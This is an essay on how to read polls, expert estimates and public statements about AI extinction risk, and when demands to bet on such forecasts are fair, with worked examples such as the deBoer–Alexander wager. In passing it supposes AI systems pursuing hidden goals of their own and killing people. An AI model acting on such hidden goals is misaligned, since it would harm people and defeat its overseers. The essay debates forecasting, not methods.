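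News reports often blur the two questions. Kommersant's *Politico*, a Russian article on the September poll, had a headline saying that 63% of Americans believe in the likelihood of an AI apocalypse, but that figure includes everyone who saw a moderate risk. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) said that about two-thirds of respondents warned of moderate risk, although only 26% chose that answer. 72news.ru gave 47.7% as the share of Americans who see such risks, with similar figures for Britain, Canada, France and Germany. That number matches support for a pause, so the site seems to have presented a policy preference as a belief about the danger.

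Kommersant's article is more careful than its headline. It points out that someone can be unsure how likely a catastrophe is and still want developers to stop until they have safety procedures.

### How the question changes the answer

Small changes in wording can change these estimates a lot. In 2023 Grace and her colleagues asked one group of researchers about catastrophe from "future AI advances" and another about catastrophe from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The first category includes the second, so the second should be no more probable. But the median estimate was 5% for the first question and 10% for the second. A third group, asked the first question with a limit of 100 years, also gave a median of 5%.

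They also cite an experiment by Karger and colleagues, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of some other rare events. AI researchers are more used to numbers and their estimates may be steadier, but no decision should depend on whether their median is 5% or 10%. A precaution worth taking at a risk of 2% or more is justified on either figure, but if the threshold were 7%, the choice would depend on which question the pollster asked.

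Few people bring up extinction when the question doesn't mention it. Portfolio describes a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This is consistent with the AI Impacts result, because a person can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still spend more time worrying about deepfakes.

The choice of respondents matters just as much. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a version of the AI Impacts question to the audience of an event on AI risk at Harvard. Even before the event, the median answer fell between 40% and 60%, about ten times the median among AI researchers in 2023. People who attend such an event probably worry about AI more than most. The organizers had also added the word "unimpeded" to the question and offered ranges instead of a blank space. Researchers at the leading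 AI companies publish less than they used to, so the AI Impacts sample probably underrepresents them.

The word "catastrophe" can also cover very different events. In late 2025, 272 experts took part in a study published as *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They thought that if companies and governments carried on as usual, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which a single very bad hurricane can cause. These figures are not estimates of p(doom), because they include events far less severe than doom and assume business as usual. The experts thought AI developers and governments had the greatest responsibility for changing business as usual.

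Survey respondents lose no money by giving careless or exaggerated answers, so polls can't settle a critic's suspicion that worried people overstate their fears. But if they do, they think disaster even less likely than they say, and even more of the support for precaution comes from people who think disaster unlikely. A bigger problem is that respondents also lose nothing by supporting a pause in a poll, and Public First didn't ask how much growth, or how many new medicines, they would give up for one.

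### Statements that name no probability

Many people first heard of extinction risk from AI through a sentence that hundreds of experts and executives signed in 2023. In the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, they agreed that the world should make it "a global priority" to reduce this risk, as it should with nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers to whole societies.

The sentence contains no probability or date. Someone who put the risk at 1% or at 90% could sign it, and people with very different estimates did. A signatory who refuses to bet on extinction hasn't contradicted anything she signed. A critic could more reasonably object that signing was easy, and ask what she has done since to make the risk a priority.

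In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a more demanding statement. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". They listed extinction among their concerns but did not say how likely it was. Their demand puts the burden of proof on developers, as the strong precautionary principle does. A ban also requires giving up far more than making something a priority does, so it needs a stronger justification.

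### People who give high numbers and keep building

People's actions don't always reveal what they believe about AI risk, and those who build AI are the clearest example. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the chance of AI doom from well-known people, including 10–25% from Dario Amodei and 10–30% from Elon Musk, who each run an AI company. The list mixes several definitions of doom, so the estimates are not strictly comparable. These estimates and Altman's 2% are all high enough to justify burdensome precautions on most people's values, yet all three men have continued to build AI.

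Their current and former employees can be gloomier. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk of extinction at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50% and gave no date. According to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Neel Nanda of DeepMind said at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high".

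These people may mean what they say even though they haven't resigned. Doubting them because they stay ignores what a resignation would achieve, just as the demand to bet ignores what a bet would achieve. Nanda has said he would leave if he didn't think his work directly reduced the risk. SmartMania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* takes his answer from a series of interviews by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour. In the same series, Palisade asked another DeepMind researcher, Mary Phuong, whether such warnings are marketing. She said viewers should be suspicious of her because an AI lab pays her.

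A chief executive can reason as Nanda does. Suppose she thinks disaster has a 20% chance if her company stays in the race, and a 22% chance if it drops out and a less careful rival replaces it. On those figures she should carry on, however frightening she finds the 20%. A critic would do better to question the 22%, since she has a financial motive to believe it. Irving also questions it. He thinks the companies exaggerate how much this is a coordination problem, and that they could stop on their own.

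Her explanation, that she keeps building only because others would, implies that she should also want a rule that binds everyone. In September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to slow down and Altman agreed with him. That fits the explanation, though a company gives up much less by calling for a joint slowdown than by stopping alone. Kommersant notes that an agreement among the companies might break American competition law, so they would probably need the government's help. A chief executive who lobbied against a binding rule would have to give another reason for carrying on. She might not believe her own 20%, or she might think the benefits of AI are worth a one-in-five risk to everyone's life.

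## When the demand to bet is fair

A demand to bet is most reasonable when someone has said that a disaster is probable and will come soon. Colbourn did so when he told Grilo that AGI was at most five years away and had about a 90% chance of leading to doom. Someone with those views can't reply that they were only warning about a possibility.

Someone who gives a high probability of catastrophe also has fewer good reasons to refuse a bet. Suppose a woman says there is a 90% chance that AI will kill everyone within five years. A sceptic offers her $100 now in return for $200 then, if the world survives. Colbourn took bets of this kind. At a real interest rate of 5%, that $200 is worth about $157 today, and she thinks she has only a one-in-ten chance of owing it, so her expected cost is about $16. Someone who puts the risk at 40% would expect to pay $94 for the same $100, and the trouble of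 drawing up a contract could easily outweigh a gain of $6. The woman might still have a good reason to refuse, such as a religious objection to gambling, but she should be able to say what it is.

A critic can also compare a forecast with the bets its author is willing to offer. One writer had predicted that AI research capacity would grow 95-trillion-fold within ten years, in a scenario described as conservative. Yet the writer would bet only that the American economy would grow by 10% in at least one of the next fifteen years. A reader pointed out that the economy had grown by more than 7% in 1984, and suggested that the writer was extremely risk-averse, didn't believe the forecast or had left out some of its conditions. The challenge is fair because the forecast was definite and the bet was much weaker.

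Whether a demand to bet is fair depends on the forecast's date as much as its probability. In September 2026 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry's claims, published a post called "No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030". Anyone who says AI will kill all humans by 2030 has made a forecast that a prepaid bet can test. But someone who gives extinction by 2030 a 5% chance also expects people to survive, so she can agree with the title and still want precautions that Marcus's readers might think unnecessary.

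### Retreating to a safer claim

Some speakers make a confident forecast and then, when a critic proposes a bet, say that they were only recommending precaution. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel described this kind of move in 2005 and called it a *motte-and-bailey*, after a type of medieval castle. People wanted to live in the *bailey*, which was pleasant but hard to defend, and when attackers came they withdrew to the *motte*, a mound with a cramped tower on top, until the danger passed. Similarly, the speaker makes a bold claim, defends a modest one when someone objects, and later goes back to the bold one as if it had survived the objection.

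A critic can check for this by comparing the speaker's wording before and after the challenge. The table gives some imagined examples.

| Before the challenge | After the challenge | What the speaker has done |
|---|---|---|
| "AI will almost certainly kill everyone by 2035." | "I only meant that we should be careful." | Swapped a forecast for a precautionary claim |
| "There is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone by 2035." | "I never said it was likely." | Repeated the original claim |
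| "AI could kill everyone by 2035." | "I would put it at 10%." | Made a vague claim precise |
| "There is a 60% chance." | "New research has persuaded me that it is 20%." | Changed her mind openly |

Only the first speaker has retreated. If she admits that "almost certainly" was too strong and stops saying it, the challenge has done some good, but if she repeats it in her next interview, she is using a motte-and-bailey.

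The check works only if both statements come from the same person. A critic who takes the forecast from one campaigner and the plea for caution from another has shown only that two people disagree. The critic also needs the original words, not a headline's paraphrase. Sceptics can fail the check too, for example by saying that AI is harmless and then, when challenged, defending only the claim that nobody has proved it will kill us by 2030.

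### Freddie deBoer's offer to Scott Alexander

In February 2026 the writer Freddie deBoer offered to bet Alexander $5,000 that AI would not seriously disrupt the American economy within three years. He complained in *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects* that most of the media had accepted wild predictions about AI without evidence. He introduced Alexander as a signatory of "the AGI 2027 thing", so *AI 2027* seems to have been one of his targets.

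He chose to bet on the economy because its terms are "more-or-less objective and measurable", in a passage quoted by Kling, in *AI and the Economy*. He thought that words like AGI let people move the goalposts. zeshen, in *zeshen's Shortform*, lists the 17 conditions that would all have to hold on 14 February 2029 for deBoer to win. For example:

- unemployment is no higher than 18%;
- GDP, after inflation, is between 30% below and 35% above its level in February 2026;
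- labour productivity has not grown by more than 8% in any year, or 20% over the three years;
- no single occupational category in the official statistics has lost half its jobs.

If even one condition failed, Alexander would win.

Alexander apparently didn't accept. According to TBPN Digest's summary of an interview with deBoer, *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), Alexander proposed a ten-year term instead, which deBoer called a motte-and-bailey. "If you really believe these things," deBoer said, "18% unemployment is not an extravagant figure."

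The figures that Alexander published four months later suggest a more innocent explanation. A straight line between his estimates for AGI in *My AI Opinions* (25% by 2027 and 50% by 2034) gives about 29% by deBoer's deadline, and AGI would probably take time to show up in economic statistics. Alexander therefore had little reason to take the bet at even odds, unless he expected something else to break one of the conditions. Ten years from the offer is early 2036, just after the date by which he gave AGI a 50% chance. To show that Alexander had retreated, deBoer would need an earlier statement in which Alexander confidently predicted an upheaval by 2029. The title of *AI 2027* gave deBoer a reason to suspect there was one, but its authors' median forecasts were already later than 2027 when they published it.

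The offer fits a different forecast slightly better. According to TBPN Digest, deBoer was also answering a claim by Amodei that half of all jobs would disappear within a couple of years. Amodei's best-known forecast, from May 2025, was narrower. He said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to 10–20%. If unemployment reached 12%, that forecast would look good, but deBoer's condition would still hold.

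Wide limits were hard to avoid, because other shocks can also disrupt an economy. The pandemic pushed American unemployment to almost 15% in April 2020. But wide limits make a win for deBoer less informative. Growth of 35% in three years is about 10.5% a year, roughly the pace of China's long boom, and deBoer would count anything up to that as normal. Alexander could also have won on a technicality. Traders on Manifold's prediction market *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* gave deBoer a 61% chance in late February 2026. On a companion page, Manifold's *Will the US economy still be normal*, they gave the condition about occupational categories only a 71% chance of holding. Some traders thought it might cover groups as small as translators, who could lose half their jobs while the rest of the economy barely changed. zeshen sided with deBoer on all the other conditions.

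A bet on one statistic is easier to interpret. *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$* (Grilo, 2025) describes a wager on average American unemployment in 2027. If it is above 8%, Grilo donates $2,000 to a cause of Manheim's choice, and otherwise Manheim donates $1,000 to one of Grilo's. In dollar terms, Manheim breaks even if unemployment has a one in three chance of exceeding 8%. But an ordinary recession could win him the bet, so even a clear result might be weak evidence about AI.

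Neither bet is about extinction. Someone could expect AI to cause little economic disruption before 2029 and still think it has a 20% chance of killing everyone by 2045.

### Predictions before the end

Critics often complain that the most pessimistic forecasts can't be tested until it is too late. In 2024 Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, made this complaint about MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky works. He put the chance of doom this century below 20%, and thought several people at MIRI put it above 80% unless the world paused AI development. He argued that anyone with enough insight to be so confident should also be able to make distinctive predictions about what happens before the disaster.

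Yudkowsky replies to this kind of complaint that endpoints can be easier to predict than the paths to them. His supporters give the example of Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. You can be almost certain that it will beat you, even though you can't predict its moves. They also give the example of a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute. Nobody can say when it will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is less than one in a quintillion.

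These examples show that Yudkowsky's principle can be true, but both endpoints are predictable for reasons people have already tested. Stockfish has beaten strong players in many games. A physicist who gives the atom a half-life of one minute also predicts that about half of a large sample will decay in the first minute, which she can check well before the hour is up. Barnett added that the chess example assumes an AI would be playing against humanity and would want to win, which is part of what he disputes.

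Yudkowsky has made at least one forecast that could be checked early. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who expected more gradual change, was frustrated by Yudkowsky's claims that reality kept surprising people like Christiano, and offered to bet on almost anything. In 2021 they compared estimates of the chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano said 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. This result favours Yudkowsky's estimate by about two to one, but the forecast was about how fast AI would improve, so the result doesn't show whether AI will kill anyone.

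Pessimists can't claim both that their theory predicts nothing before the end and that recent events support it. If a theory of doom and its rivals make the same observations equally likely, those observations shouldn't change anyone's credence. So someone who says progress in chatbots has made her more worried must have thought such progress more likely if doom was coming. She should be able to say what she would have expected to see if it wasn't.

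The complaint also applies to some optimists. Two people might both expect AI systems to become powerful and pursue their own goals, but one thinks the systems will kill us and the other thinks they will treat us well. Both expect to see the same things until late in the process, so neither can fairly call only the other's view untestable. Sceptics who do make early predictions can get them wrong. Alexander accused Pinker of repeatedly predicting since 2019 that AI was close to its limits, only for the next models to overcome the weaknesses that Pinker and other critics had pointed to. In 2023 Pinker noted that chatbots couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and doubted that they would improve exponentially.

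A critic who asks for an early prediction should let the forecaster say how quickly she expects the change to happen. Someone who expects AI to eliminate half of all jobs in ten years need not expect it to eliminate 5% in the first year. If the share of jobs eliminated doubled every year, it would be about 0.1% after one year and 6% after seven. A forecaster who expects that pattern would be right to refuse a bet on 5% in the first year, but could reasonably bet on 5% after seven.

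### Exaggeration and false alarms

Some sceptics suspect that people exaggerate dangers because frightening statements get attention. They often cite the climate scientist Stephen Schneider, who told *Discover* magazine in 1989 that scientists have a duty to report all their doubts, but also want to reduce dangers, which takes public support and therefore media coverage. He concluded that "we have to offer up scary scenarios" and mention few doubts. He called this a "double ethical bind" and said that each scientist must decide on the right balance "between being effective and being honest", adding, "I hope that means being both."

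The economist Julian Simon, who thought environmentalists greatly exaggerated the world's problems, quoted the passage in 1996. His version began with "Scientists should consider stretching the truth" and left out Schneider's last sentence. Schneider objected that he had never said those words and that leaving out the last sentence changed the meaning. He was right about the quotation, but his original remark still gives listeners a reason for concern. A scientist who leaves out her doubts to get more coverage misleads people even if she also hopes to be honest, and they will find it harder to believe her next warning.

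Simon had won a wager against Paul Ehrlich on the prices of five metals in the 1980s, and in 1995 he offered to bet that human welfare would keep improving. Ehrlich and Schneider replied by proposing bets of $1,000 on each of 15 trends, including rising temperatures and shrinking forests. Simon declined. He compared them to people who are asked to bet on how athletes will perform at the next Olympics and want to bet on the condition of the track instead. He thought the proposed bets would test the wrong claim, so his refusal didn't show that he expected temperatures to fall. Many people who worry about AI likewise think that shorting the market would test the wrong claim.

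Evidence on whether false alarms reduce trust is mixed. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter reported in 2009 that a one-standard-deviation rise in the local false-alarm rate was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths from American tornadoes. But when Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed coastal residents after two hurricanes in 1996, they found that unnecessary evacuation orders had done little to discourage people from leaving next time. In a 2015 experiment, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had people decide whether to treat roads against ice. Reducing false alarms made only a small difference to whether people followed the advice, and telling them the probability of freezing helped more.

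These studies concern dangers people have seen before, so they may not predict how the public would react if AI had killed nobody by 2030. The experiment does support Roulston and Smith's advice to state the probability and let people decide.

### Five questions for a worried speaker

A critic can learn more by asking direct questions than by proposing one bet and interpreting a refusal. Nina, a hypothetical campaigner, wants a law requiring companies to show they can control their AI systems before they build more powerful ones. A critic asks her how likely AI is to kill everyone by the end of 2040, then asks four more questions.

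| Question | Nina's answer | Can they bet on it? |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is the disaster by the end of 2040? | 12% | Yes, with a prepaid bet |
| How likely is it if governments don't pass the law? | 15% | Yes, if they call off the bet when the law passes |
| How likely is it if they do pass the law? | 6% | Yes, if they call off the bet when the law doesn't pass |
| What is the lowest probability at which the law would be worth it? | 5% | No |
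| What observation would change her answers? | A reliable test for hidden goals in AI systems by the end of 2028 | Only on whether the test appears |

Her first answer follows from the next two if she thinks governments have a one-in-three chance of passing the law, since a third of 6% plus two-thirds of 15% is 12%. Her threshold is based on the law doing 3 units of harm and the disaster doing 100. She estimates that the law would cut the risk by 60%, from 15% to 6%, so it is worth having if the risk without it is above 3 / (0.6 × 100), or 5%. She puts that risk at 15%, so she should support the law.

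The bets would reveal less than the critic might hope. If Nina could otherwise borrow at 2% after inflation, she should promise to repay at most about $150 at the end of 2040 in exchange for $100 today. The limit would be about $155 if the bet were void when the law passes, and about $140 if it were void when the law doesn't pass. These limits are so close that her choices would barely distinguish a credence of 6% from one of 15%.

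Nobody can bet on Nina's threshold, but the critic can check whether she applies it consistently. If a stricter law would cost 10 and do no more good, its threshold would be about 17%, and Nina should oppose it. If she supports it, the critic can ask whether she has understated the risk or wants the law for some other reason.

The critic can check her last answer in a similar way. Suppose she gives the test for hidden goals a 25% chance of appearing by the end of 2028, and says it would lower her estimate without the law from 15% to 3%. If the test appeared, the law would no longer be worth its cost. But if it doesn't appear, her estimate must rise to 19%, because 0.25 × 3% + 0.75 × 19% = 15%. If she says her estimate would stay at 15% in that case, her figures are inconsistent. The critic can also write down her answer now and see in 2029 whether she keeps to it.

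If Nina had spent the previous year telling audiences that AI *will* kill everyone by 2040, her answer to the first question would show that she had exaggerated, without anyone having to stake money.

### Betting on protective laws

In August 2026 the AI safety researcher Simon Lermen suggested that worried people could also bet on the success of policies that would make survival more likely, such as an American moratorium on new data centres or a meaningful agreement between the United States and China. If the policy passes, the bettor wins money and expects to live longer, so she can use it. If it fails, she loses money, but she might not have lived long enough to spend it.

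Suppose a woman thinks a moratorium has a 10% chance of passing by 2030. She gives herself a 95% chance of living to enjoy her savings if it passes, but only 60% if it doesn't. A ticket pays $100 if the moratorium passes. If she cares only about money she can spend, she should pay up to about $15 for the ticket, because at that price her expected gain (0.1 × 0.95 × $85) roughly equals her expected loss (0.9 × 0.6 × $15). Someone who also gave the moratorium a 10% chance but thought AI harmless should pay no more than $10.

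Lermen's idea avoids the main problem with a direct bet on extinction, but it is a poor test of belief because the price a bettor would pay depends both on how likely they think the policy is to pass and on how much they think it would improve their chance of survival. Someone who thought AI harmless and the moratorium 15% likely would also pay up to $15. To tell the two people apart, a critic would have to ask each how likely they thought the moratorium was, and take their word for it. If many bettors expected the policy to help them survive, the market price would also overstate the policy's chance of passing.

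People who discussed the proposal also doubted that money would always be worth more after a policy passed. If the policy led to safe AI and great abundance, an extra $100 might matter little. Someone who wanted to spend her winnings on reducing the risk might value them most after a partial success, when there was still work to do, and least if the danger had passed or the cause was hopeless. Lermen had been thinking mainly of what people could buy for themselves.

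Another objection was that such a bet gives people a reason to interfere with the outcome. A worrier who bets $100 on a moratorium has a little more reason to campaign for it, but whoever takes the other side can win her $100 by helping to block it. The effect of a $100 bet is negligible compared with what companies already spend on lobbying. If the stakes ran to millions, opponents of the moratorium could make money by defeating it, and legislators or their staff could bet on votes they could influence. The worrier's stake would also be tied up until the bet ended, so she couldn't give that money to the campaign for the moratorium.
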